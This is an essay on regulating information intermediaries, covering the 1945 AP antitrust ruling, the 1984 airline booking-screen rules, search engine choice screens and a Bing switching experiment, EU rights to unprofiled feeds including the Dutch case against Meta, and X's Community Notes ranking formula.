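Long before publishers depended on Google, American authorities dealt with two intermediaries that businesses could not do without. The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative of newspapers, let its members keep the agency's news from a local competitor. American Airlines and United Airlines owned the computer systems on which travel agents booked flights, and listed their own flights first. The Supreme Court opened up the AP in 1945, and a regulator changed the booking systems in 1984. Both remedies have had decades to work or fail, far longer than any remedy aimed at search engines or feeds.

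### How a newspaper could shut out its rival

In 1942 the AP had 1,247 member newspapers in the United States, which shared its costs and supplied it with news from their own districts. The bylaws, which the U.S. Supreme Court describes in *Associated Press v. United States*, barred the agency from serving anyone else. They also barred members from giving outsiders their "spontaneous" news, meaning news of events such as fires, as opposed to stories a paper had dug up itself. A newspaper outside the AP therefore could not get the agency's reports or buy local reports of such events from its members. These obligations bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, and those 1,179 had 83% of the circulation.

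A paper that competed with no existing member could join the AP easily, since the board could admit it without charge. Until 1900, the local member had an absolute veto over a competitor's application. An Illinois court then ruled against the AP, which reorganised in New York and replaced the veto with a "right of protest" that only four-fifths of all the members could override. *The Associated Press Antitrust Suit* (Blanchard, 1987) reports that 100 newspapers applied for membership despite such rights between 1900 and 1928. Six got in, none of them in the same city as the member holding the right. Four more applied between 1929 and 1941, and all failed.

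Members had little reason to vote for an applicant, because each might want the others' help against his own competitor. The oldest members also had the most say in choosing the board, because their bonds carried extra votes.

Marshall Field III, heir to a department store fortune, ran into these rules in December 1941, when he founded the *Chicago Sun*, a morning paper that supported President Roosevelt. Its main competitor, the *Chicago Tribune*, held the right of protest, and the *Tribune*'s publisher, Colonel Robert McCormick, detested Roosevelt's policies. Field offered $250,000 for another Chicago paper's unused morning membership, but the owner refused to sell. McCormick applied for membership for an afternoon paper that he had no plans to start. He later admitted that he wanted to give Chicago's other members a reason to keep their own rights of protest.

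By then the Justice Department was investigating, and in April 1942 the AP's members agreed to let a simple majority admit a competitor. They then rejected the *Sun* by 684 votes to 287, as Time magazine reported. Even a successful applicant would have had to pay a tenth of everything the AP had collected since 1900 from members in the same city and field. The Supreme Court put the price at $1,432,143 for a New York morning paper and $416,632 for a Chicago one. (The Chicago figure may come from a different formula. Blanchard's notes give $334,250 for the tenth and $416,632 for three times the current assessment.)

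It is unclear how much the *Sun* lost by being excluded from the AP. The Justice Department found that every other American morning paper with a circulation of at least 25,000 had access to the AP's service. The *Sun* sold about 900,000 copies at first and less than a quarter of that several weeks later, and some estimated its losses at $100,000 a week. But many of the early buyers must have been curious, and a new paper without its own printing plant would have struggled against the *Tribune* anyway. Several of McCormick's advisers suggested letting Field into the AP and waiting for his expenses to drive him out of business.

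### The ruling and the dissents

The government sued the AP in August 1942 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against restraints of trade. A district court ruled for the government without a full trial because the AP admitted what its bylaws contained. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 1945 by five votes to three.

The AP argued that it had no monopoly. Two other agencies, the United Press and the International News Service, sold news to anyone who reached terms with them, and readers could get the AP's reports by buying a member's paper. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, answered that members of a service could break the law by combining to deny it to competitors, even if the service was not indispensable. Black also rejected the claim that the First Amendment put the AP beyond the Sherman Act: "Freedom to publish means freedom for all, and not for some." In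 a separate opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter gave more weight to readers' interest in receiving news from as many sources as possible.

The remedy was narrower than this language suggests. Members could no longer set or waive admission conditions for a competitor in their own city and field, and the new bylaws had to state that the AP would ignore the effect on competition when considering applications. The Court did not order the AP to serve every newspaper that asked. As Justice William Douglas pointed out, the AP could have stopped admitting anybody, which would have raised a different legal question.

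Justice Owen Roberts, joined by the Chief Justice, thought the Court was taking from the AP's members something they had made. He argued that anyone could send a reporter to cover events, and that the AP merely kept its own accounts of them for those who paid. Morning papers served by the United Press had 64% of the circulation, compared with 96% for those served by the AP, and some large papers had prospered without the AP. Roberts feared that the decision was "a first step in the shackling of the press" and might leave one dominant agency. Justice Frank Murphy did not rule out such an order in principle, but he wanted the government to prove at a trial that the bylaws did harm. He thought that intervening in the press on so little evidence would set a precedent that a worse government could use.

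Murphy had the stronger argument. The majority inferred the harm largely from the text of the bylaws, and the record contained little about newspapers that had failed or never opened because they lacked AP copy. The fear of government control over content was less relevant to this order. As Black noted in reply, the order did not force anyone to print anything, while the AP's own bylaws required members to print some of its news.

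### What happened to the AP's membership

The AP changed its bylaws on 28 November 1945 and admitted the *Sun* by 949 votes to 34, with what *Time* called "considerable reluctance". In its *Modification of Judgment* (1946), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York lifted several of its restrictions because the AP had complied. The AP could then restore its bans on sharing news with outsiders, because outsiders now had a fair chance of becoming members.

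Time's *The Colonel's Caucus* describes how McCormick waited for the AP's president to close the annual meeting, then called the members back to order and got them to vote, 114 to 30, to ask Congress for an exemption from the antitrust laws. A bill granting the exemption failed after the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee refused to bring it to a vote.

Access changed within months of the ruling and stayed changed. The judgment was still in force in July 2019, when the Justice Department included it in a list of old cases it might ask the courts to close (Department of Justice's *Judgment Termination Initiative* (2019)). It dealt with who could join the AP and on what terms, so it still applied when the AP moved from teleprinters to satellite and then to the internet.

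Blanchard concludes that the Associated Press was stronger after the suit than before. In a letter to the Justice Department from around 2010, the AP counted about 1,300 daily newspapers as members. That was only slightly more than in 1942, but the country had lost some 400 dailies in between, so the AP's share of the country's dailies had grown considerably. Roberts's prediction about a single agency partly came true. The International News Service merged into the United Press in 1958, and the combined company declined badly in the 1980s. Open membership may have helped the AP outlast it, but the closure of the afternoon papers that had bought the United Press service is at least as likely a cause.

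The ruling did not affect how the AP's reporters and editors chose and wrote the news. If anything, it extended their influence, because more papers could now take the AP wire, and the wire editors Gieber studied mostly passed on its selection. Field's readers gained a paper that ran AP reports alongside different opinions, but the reports were the same ones McCormick's readers got.

### Flights on the first screen

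Before people could book flights online, most went to a travel agent, who typed the route and date into a computer reservation system and chose from the flights on the screen. The two largest systems were American Airlines' Sabre and United Airlines' Apollo. Both also showed other airlines' flights, because agents had little use for a system that covered only one airline. Those other airlines relied on their competitors' software to reach passengers. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, found that before 1984 the systems used biased screens that put the owner's flights first.

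The order of flights mattered because agents were busy and a screen held only a few flights. American found in 1982 that agents chose a flight from the first screen 92% of the time, and the flight on the first line more than half the time. Some of this reflects the quality of the flights, as it does with clicks on search results. But Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress in 1983 that preferential display was the competitive reason for creating the system.

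A ranking formula could do this by adding penalty points. Suppose an agent asks for a flight at 9:00, and the system scores each option by adding its journey time in minutes to the number of minutes between its departure and 9:00. The flight with the lowest score is listed first, and the screen has room for three flights. The flights and scores below are invented.

| Flight | Minutes from 9:00 | Journey (of which waiting to connect) | Plain score | 60 points added to rivals | Waiting time counted twice |
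|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, 9:00 | 0 | 290 (70) | 290, 1st | 350, 4th | 360, 4th |
| Owner, 9:30 | 30 | 270 (25) | 300, 2nd | 300, 1st | 325, 1st |
| Owner, 8:00 | 60 | 265 (25) | 325, 3rd | 325, 2nd | 350, 3rd |
| Owner, 11:00 | 120 | 210 (0) | 330, 4th | 330, 3rd | 330, 2nd |

Either penalty moves the rival's flight from the top line to the second screen, where few agents would look. The first is openly based on the airline's name. The second applies the same rule to every airline and has a reasonable justification, because travelers dislike waiting at airports, but an owner that knows its own connections are short can still choose it to push rivals down the list.

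### The 1984 rules

Airlines without a system of their own complained about biased screens, high fees and the owners' use of booking data against them. The Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airline industry, investigated, and the Board issued rules that took effect in November 1984. According to GAO, the main rules required owners to keep screens unbiased, share the data their systems generated at a reasonable cost, and charge every airline booking fees on the same terms. On the main display, a system could not use an airline's identity to order flights and had to apply its other criteria consistently. In the example, the rules would prohibit the 60-point penalty but allow the double counting of waiting time.

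The Board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation inherited the rules. Nobody inspected each screen, but a booking system's owner had to disclose its ranking criteria and their weights to anyone who asked. A rival airline could therefore work out where its flights should appear and complain if they were misplaced. Airlines had the money and motive to check, unlike ordinary travellers. Few companies that rank information today disclose as much about their methods.

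According to GAO, the rules reduced the owners' incremental revenue, the money they earned from passengers who would otherwise have flown with another airline. But agents still booked a disproportionate number of flights with the airline that had supplied their computers, which the industry called the "halo effect". It is hard to tell how much of this was due to bias, because airlines also paid agents bonuses for loyalty, and an agency in Dallas, where American was the largest airline, would probably have chosen Sabre and sold many American tickets even if the screen had been perfectly fair.

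Some of the bias had moved from the ranking of flights to the design of the systems. An airline that owned a reservation system often ran its internal system on the same computers, while other airlines connected from outside. Agents could therefore book the owner's seats more easily and be more confident that the booking had gone through. A 1992 GAO report, which called for closer monitoring of the industry, found that airlines disagreed about how much this mattered. American and United said the remaining differences had minimal effect on bookings, though they were working to remove them. Most other airline officials, like the companies running the two smaller systems, saw a significant advantage for the owners. These officials believed it would last until the owners separated their reservation systems from their internal ones.

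Ranking disputes also continued. The Department of Transportation was still amending its display rules in December 1997. It wrote in the Federal Register (1997), the government's official journal, that it could use its general power against unfair and deceptive practices to pursue abuses the new rule had missed. Banning one ranking criterion had left others available, so the regulator had to keep responding to new ones.

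### The end of the rules, and their partial return

In January 2004, the Department of Transportation announced in the Federal Register (2004) that it was ending twenty years of regulation. The law firm Sheppard Mullin (2004) told its clients that the decision would remove even the ban on biased displays, but the ban stayed in force for a transition period of about six months. The Department of Justice had given two of the reasons in its comments. Airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, so the owners no longer had flights of their own to favour, and the internet offered a way to bypass the systems. The Justice Department also asked regulators to look closely at any airline that tried to buy a stake again.

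Both reasons were sound but incomplete, because a booking system that no airline owns can still sell an airline the top line on the screen. While the Department was deciding, the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger competition law, had argued that the rules should instead be extended to websites, where passengers were beginning to see rankings without a travel agent's help.

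Europe kept its regulation. A July 1988 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive described principles for reservation systems that the European Civil Aviation Conference had just agreed. A binding code followed in 1989. It set the order of the main display, with non-stop flights first, then other direct flights, then connections, as well as forbidding the use of an airline's identity in ranking. This left systems much less room to devise ranking penalties that favoured particular airlines. The European Union adopted a shorter code in 2009 that still required a neutral main display, and the European Commission reviewed it in 2020 without withdrawing it.

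The United States partly reversed itself in 2016 by again adopting a federal rule on how flights appear, which was in force in July 2026. eCFR's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016) covers any system run by an airline or ticket agent that combines several airlines' flights for sale in the United States, whether a travel agent or a passenger uses it. The system must list the flights that best fit the user's chosen criteria, such as price or journey time, above the rest. A system that favours an airline by name must state at the top of every page of results that the order is not neutral.

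The later rule applies more widely than the 1984 rule but forbids less, because it mainly requires bias to be disclosed. How well a notice protects passengers depends on whether they read it and are willing to search again elsewhere. The later rule also lets airlines keep their flights off a site, so even a neutral list may be incomplete.

The screens became fairer, and the 1984 rules kept them so for about twenty years. But the Board had written those rules for airline-owned systems on travel agents' desks, and they lost most of their purpose when airlines sold the systems and passengers began to book for themselves. The AP order did not have this problem, because a membership rule applies however the news travels. Such a rule is also easier to enforce. Field knew whether the AP had admitted him, whereas an airline that dropped from the first line to the fourth had to work out whether the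 formula had treated it unfairly or its connecting flights simply took too long.

Under these airline rules, software still ranked the flights, and nobody seriously proposed that people should do it instead. The regulators wanted to settle which factors the software could use. At first, a human agent still read the list and could scroll past a bad suggestion. When passengers began booking for themselves, they saw the ranked list without the agent's experience of what might be missing from it.

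## Letting users choose: search engine choice screens and feeds without profiling

The airline rules limited what a ranking formula could take into account. Two newer measures instead make it easier for people to avoid a formula. A choice screen asks people which search engine they want when they set up a phone or browser, rather than giving them a default. For social media, the European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, the use of data about a person's behaviour to decide what to show them.

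Few people seem to have taken up either offer. They may be content with what the software selects for them, or they may keep whatever they are given, especially when the alternative is hard to find. If they are content, making it easier to switch will change little, and that shouldn't cause much concern. A large experiment on search engines partly separated the two explanations.

### Paying people to try Bing

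Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches and spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and phones. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, published in January, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users through the survey site Prolific in spring 2024. In total, 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them mainly used Google, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into four groups.

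| Group | What the researchers did | Bing's share of searches soon afterwards | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | about 1% | about 1% |
| Active Choice | Asked people to choose a default and helped them set it | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Switch Bonus | Paid $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 60% | 22% |
| Default Change | Paid $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 73% | 40% |

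When the researchers simply asked people to choose a search engine, almost nobody left Google. Bing's share in the Active Choice group rose from 0.7% to 1.9%. The effect was larger among people who started with Bing, where Google's share rose from 3.8% to 18%. The group had only 32 Bing users, but the result suggests that a choice screen on every computer could increase Google's lead.

Paying people led far more of them to switch. Bing received 31% of searches when users were offered $1 to use it for two weeks, 64% when they were offered $10 and 74% when they were offered $25. Many Google users therefore had only a slight preference for Google, while some would not switch even for $25.

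After the two weeks, a third of those who had switched to Bing for $10 chose to keep it without further payment. Their opinion of Bing relative to Google had risen by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2, which closed roughly a third of the original gap. In a later survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

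### Separating effort, beliefs and inattention

Google may lead because it is better, because people underestimate Bing, because switching takes effort, or because many people never think about it. Allcott and colleagues put these possibilities into a model in which the share of people who end up away from their default is

share = (1 − φ) × S

where φ is the fraction who never reconsider their search engine. S is the fraction of everyone else who believe that the alternative is better by enough to justify the effort of switching. The groups differ in ways that allow the researchers to estimate each part.

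The Active Choice group had to choose a search engine and got help switching, while the control group was not asked to choose and got no help. If effort were keeping many people on Google, Bing should have gained far more in the Active Choice group. The small difference between the groups implies a switching cost of less than a cent per two weeks. Inattention could also contribute to the difference, but only among the few people who already preferred Bing.

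The Active Choice and Switch Bonus groups both deliberately chose a search engine without being paid for their choice, but the Switch Bonus group had first been offered money to use Bing for two weeks. Allcott and colleagues therefore attribute the later difference between the groups, 2.5% against 22%, to experience with Bing.

To measure inattention, they compared the Switch Bonus group with the Default Change group. Both had tried Bing, but the researchers asked only the Switch Bonus group to choose again. Suppose that 22% of the Default Change group would also have chosen Bing if asked. Bing's share in that group started at 73%, so about 51 percentage points came from people who would have preferred Google. Its share later fell to 40%, which means that about 18 of those 51 points, or 35%, came from people who never switched back. The full model similarly estimates that 34% of users are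 permanently inattentive, with a range of uncertainty from 20% to 41%. Among people in the Default Change group who still used Bing, 42% said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

The evidence on experience may reflect habit as much as discovery. Someone who has used Bing for two weeks knows where things are on the page, whether or not its results are better than expected. Allcott and colleagues accept both interpretations and find that their predictions hardly change. But if two weeks are enough to form a habit, years of using Google must have formed one too, so people's stated preference for Google is partly a result of the default.

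The participants also earned money by answering surveys, and they were younger and better educated than American adults as a whole. The experiment left out phones, where changing the search engine may be harder. The researchers had possible conflicts of interest. Three of the five had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had been a litigation consultant for Google. Microsoft also supplied data for one part of the study.

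Allcott and colleagues used the model to predict how several policies would affect the American desktop search market, where they put Bing's share at 11%.

| Simulated policy | Change in Bing's share | Effect on the average user, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when Chrome is installed | +1.3 points | small gain |
| No effort, inattention or mistaken beliefs | +13 points | gain worth $6 |
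| Bing as the default in every browser | +39 points | loss worth $73 |
| Bing as the default, with a choice screen some time later | +15 points | almost none |

The loss in the third row comes from people who strongly prefer Google but would not get round to switching back. Showing a choice screen after people have used Bing for a while avoids most of this loss, because they have then tried both search engines. These results come from simulations that extend a two-month experiment to a whole market, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact sizes.

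### Choice screens on phones

After the European Commission ruled against Google's Android contracts in 2018, Google added a choice screen to new Android phones in Europe. A study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which Allcott and colleagues cite, found that the screen had little effect on which search engines people used. The first version was also flawed because Google made its rivals bid for places on it. Google began listing them for free only in 2021.

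The result was different in Russia, where Google reached a settlement with the competition authority in 2017. Google stopped requiring phone makers to install its search as the only option and added a choice screen to Android. The share of Android searches made on Yandex, a Russian search engine, rose from under 40% that year to about half in 2019. Russians knew Yandex well and many already used it on their computers, whereas few Europeans had tried the small search engines on their choice screen. This fits the American finding that experience matters more than the effort of switching. The comparison is loose, though, because the settlement also changed the phone makers' contracts.

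*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a more direct test on phones, part of an experiment with 15 groups, nine on iPhones and six on desktop computers. Some iPhone users must choose from a list of Google, Yahoo, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Ecosia. Others get the same list with Google last or missing, and one group has its default changed automatically to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy. A second round after a delay will show whether people keep the change. Kandula and colleagues were still collecting data when they wrote the paper, shortly after an American court announced its remedies against Google in September 2025.

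### The American remedies

That court had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale. He let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, under agreements of no more than a year. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors" so that they can improve their results.

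The final judgment runs for six years. According to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*, most of it was due to take effect in mid-2026, after a technical committee had been set up to oversee it.

Allcott and colleagues doubt that sharing data would help rivals much. From Bing's records of 43,991 new search terms, they estimate that access to Google's data would raise the rate at which Bing's users click on the top result from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of the study speculative. But in the experiment, even reversing the order of Bing's results did not measurably reduce the number of people who stayed with it. If a fairly large change in quality has so little effect on people's choice, a small improvement is unlikely to persuade many people to switch to Bing.

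Both sides have appealed. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google vice president Mulholland (2026) argues that "people use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to", and says Apple and Mozilla testified that they chose Google for its quality. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals in February (*Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, Bloomberg Law, 2026). *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that they object in particular to Google's freedom to share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Without a ban on paying for default placement, the states warn, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (*States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, Law360).

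The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. The two sides had jointly asked for one to be held as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### A legal right to another feed

The EU's Digital Services Act lets social media platforms keep their ranking but gives users a right to avoid the personalised version. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors that their recommendation systems use. Where a platform offers more than one way of ordering posts, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control they can reach "directly and easily" from the place where the posts appear. Article 38 also requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer an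 option that does not use profiling. This option is often a chronological list of posts from accounts the user follows, but the law does not require that.

This wording leaves a lot to the designer. In a complaint against YouTube, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that the control should be at the top of the feed or window, where people begin, and that a platform does not meet the requirement if users have to search through its settings. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that access to unprofiled feeds was limited on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, and that Facebook did a poor job of saving people's choices.

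The Dutch group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over the same problem shortly before the Netherlands' parliamentary election in October 2025. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds without profiling. But according to Bits of Freedom (2025), the apps always opened on the profiled feed, even for people who had previously chosen the alternative, and people who chose the alternative lost direct access to features such as private messages.

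On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta was breaking the law. It reasoned that people who move to another part of the app have not decided to return to a profiled feed, and that making them choose again each time caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to remember the choice when users changed sections or closed the app, and to make the option easier to find where it was missing or hidden. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

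Meta argued that the order should lapse after the election because the matter would no longer be urgent, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, points out that if both were true, Meta could hardly have complied before the order lapsed. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, though technical faults delayed them until mid-March for around 4% of users.

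Meta also appealed, then dropped its main objections just before the hearing, reserving the right to raise them in a full trial. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Under the original limit, Meta would have stopped accumulating penalties after 50 days. Bits of Freedom also lost an argument about Instagram's iPhone app, where users reach the other feed through a small downward arrow next to "For You". The judges thought people would recognise the arrow as a menu. Neither court ordered Meta to restore the features missing from the unprofiled feed, because Bits of Freedom had not made a specific claim about them.

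Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but not reconsider the facts. For now, the order applies only to users in the Netherlands. According to Bits of Freedom's *Where do we stand in our legal fight* (2026), people elsewhere in Europe will have to wait for the same freedom. Meta maintains that the European Commission and other regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound, but notes that the Commission has not explained what a compliant control would look like.

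China adopted a similar right earlier. Rules that took effect in March 2022 require services that recommend content to offer either an option that does not use personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Services must also let users choose or delete the labels used to profile them. The rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", so a feed without personalisation still follows the government's guidance.

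Some American states have gone further for children by changing the default. California's 2024 law bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees, though minors can still see posts from accounts they follow. New York passed a similar law that year, but it takes effect only after the state's attorney general finishes the detailed rules. NetChoice, an association of technology companies, challenged the California law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of it stand for the time being, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default. The judges thought a feed's status as protected speech could depend on how each platform's algorithm works, so NetChoice could not settle the question for all its members at once.

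### How many people switch

No platform appears to have published how many people use the unprofiled feed it offers under the EU law. The Commission doesn't have this figure either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research into how users interact with recommendation systems, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

Twitter, now X, offers the best available comparison because its option to turn off ranking has moved. When it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it said that about 2% of users had opted out, according to VentureBeat's *Twitter says its enhanced timeline is working*. The company took this as a sign that people liked the change, but VentureBeat pointed out that some users might not have noticed it and others might not have known they could opt out. The setting was "several submenus deep" in the app, according to Fox Business' *1 Weird New Metric Twitter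 Investors Should Watch*.

By 2023 the chronological feed had its own tab next to the ranked one, and 24% of the participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues were already using it. The tab probably explains part of the difference from Twitter's earlier figure. But Twitter's figure covered all users a few months after the change, while the experiment's covered regular users on a survey panel. The company's new owner had also given some people fresh reasons to distrust its ranking.

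Many of those regular users do not seem to have felt strongly about which feed they had, much like the Google users who moved to Bing for a dollar. Of those who had to change feeds for the experiment, 22.7% dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could keep theirs. But payment may have persuaded some reluctant people to stay in the experiment.

It is harder to tell whether people keep an unprofiled feed once they have chosen it. The Facebook and Instagram apps used to undo the choice, so a fall in use would have been weak evidence of what people wanted. The new Dutch design makes it possible to measure how long people keep the unprofiled feed, if Meta releases the data or a regulator demands it.

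Low use of optional controls extends beyond feeds. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) uses company documents from American lawsuits to show that often fewer than 2% of minors used safety features such as screen-time tools and parental controls at Meta and TikTok. The documents also suggest that the features' design may have made them less effective. Teenagers' reluctance to limit screen time differs from adults' indifference to profiling, but in both cases the control is designed by a company that earns money from the use it reduces.

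### Content, or kept in place?

The search experiment strongly supports the view that most people are content, at least in the sense that they choose Google when asked directly and switching is easy. In its first survey, 61% of users called Google a lot better than Bing, while 1.3% said the reverse. Google users could switch for free, and hardly any did. Bing users offered the same choice were more likely to switch to Google than Google users were to leave it.

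But people were content with Google partly because they did not know the alternative well. If they had known Bing's quality as well as they knew Google's, a two-week trial would not have persuaded a third of those who took it up to keep using Bing. The default therefore protects Google in a way that a choice screen cannot remove, because most people never find out whether they would like something else. Still, two-thirds of those who tried Bing went back to Google, so the result does not show that people in general would prefer Bing.

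The argument that design determines what people use is stronger for feeds than for search engines. Meta's apps returned people to the profiled feed after they had explicitly chosen another one, which can't be justified by saying that users are content with the profiled feed. The figures from X also suggest that more people use a chronological feed when they can see it. But people given chronological feeds in the large Facebook and Instagram experiment spent much less time on those platforms. Time spent can't show whether they liked those feeds less or were glad to do something else.

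### Who sets the default

Changing the default moves far more people than offering a choice, but it does not necessarily leave them better off. In the simulations, Bing gained 30 times as much from being the universal default as from a choice screen, largely by keeping people who would have preferred Google. A third of users never reconsider, so whoever sets the default in effect chooses for them, and also decides which service the other users get to know first.

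Google now gets much of the power to set defaults by paying browser and phone makers, and the American court still allows those payments but requires the deals to be renewed every year. If the states win their appeal and the payments stop, Apple will still decide which search engine an iPhone starts with, and it could keep choosing Google without being paid. If a regulator decided instead, it would gain influence over where millions of people get their information. That may be tolerable when the regulator can only favour a commercial rival, but it is more troubling when the default is a news feed and the government has views about the news. California leaves the decision about a child's feed to parents, who know the child but can only allow or refuse the feed the company has designed.

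The Dutch order gives no such power to a regulator. Each user sets a personal default, which the platform has to respect until the user changes it. This helps people who have already decided to leave the profiled feed, but not those who have never tried the other one. The European Commission has begun to examine the default itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists highly personalised recommendations, infinite scroll and autoplay among the app's features that may harm users. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta in July.

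A delayed choice screen would deal with both inattention and inexperience, because people would use an alternative search engine for a while and then have to choose. Allcott and colleagues simulate it with Bing because their model has only two search engines. In a real market, somebody would have to decide which competitor gets the trial period. Selling it would favour the richest companies, as Google's auction for places on the Android choice screen did. Assigning people to competitors at random would avoid giving one company or official that decision, but some people would spend a few weeks with a search engine they dislike.

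## Community Notes: selection by volunteers and a formula

Community Notes gives volunteers on X a small part in deciding what the service shows, whereas choice screens and unprofiled feeds only let people pick between services. When a post looks misleading, a volunteer can write a short note with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the note. A formula then selects the notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other. A selected note appears directly under the post for everyone who sees it.

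Twitter (now X) began testing the program in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be favourable. An organised group could exploit this rule, and a large like-minded group could satisfy it without organising. The company's engineers replaced it with what researchers call bridging-based ranking, which rewards approval from different sides. Facebook's feed formula, by contrast, gives points for a reaction regardless of who else reacts the same way.

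### How the formula works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. The software tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater intercept, which is higher for lenient raters.
- iₙ is the note intercept, the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else in the formula.
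- fᵤ is the rater factor, a positive or negative number that stands for the rater's viewpoint.
- fₙ is the note factor, which shows the viewpoint the note appeals to.

The software receives no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that best fit the ratings, so people who consistently rate notes the same way end up with similar factors. The fitting also penalises large values, and the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The software therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint as far as it can, and the note's intercept reflects only the remainder. In the 2022 version, a note appeared on Twitter if its intercept was at least 0.40. At −0.08 or below it counted as not helpful, and anything in between needed more ratings.

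In this invented example, three notes get ten ratings each. The overall mean is 0.3, and all the raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0). Raters on side A have a factor of +1, and those on side B have a factor of −1. The intercepts follow from the formula and the published penalties, with each penalty counted once per note.

| Note | "Helpful" from side A | "Helpful" from side B | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
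|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only side A rated it | 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |
| Popular with side A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Broader support | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |

The last two notes have the same share of favourable ratings, so a simple vote could not separate them. But viewpoint fully explains the ratings of the note popular with side A, for which the formula predicts 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.50 = 1 from side A and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.50 = 0 from side B. The note with unanimous ratings scores lowest because, without a rating from side B, the software cannot distinguish a helpful note from one that side A simply agrees with.

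Twitter ran this calculation twice. After the first run it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the outcome less than two-thirds of the time, along with people who had written poorly received notes. This removed about half the raters. It keeps out careless and malicious people, but it also excludes anyone who persistently disagrees with the consensus.

### What a published note does

In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users and showed a random selection of them notes under misleading posts. Those who saw a note rated highly by the formula were about 26% less likely to agree with the post, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate randomised test on Twitter itself, people who could see the note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet it. The researchers were evaluating their own employer's product, but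 random assignment makes these results fairly solid.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the engineers who now run the program, summarises later studies. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and raised the odds that the author would delete the post by 103%, which would turn a 10% chance of deletion into about 18%. Neither team could assign notes at random, so both had to estimate how the same posts would have spread without them. The 46% cut also applies only to reposts made after the note is attached, so it has little effect on a post's total spread if most of the reposting has already happened.

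Published notes also seem to be accurate, at least on subjects with good official sources. Allen and colleagues checked notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97% of them entirely accurate.

### Notes that arrive late or never

Most notes are never published. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the share that remain at "Needs More Ratings" at 88%, and it has hardly changed in three years. Disagreement among volunteers is part of the reason, but many notes also receive too few ratings for the formula to assess. Miller and colleagues calculate that a note needs about ten ratings to be published, and 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer.

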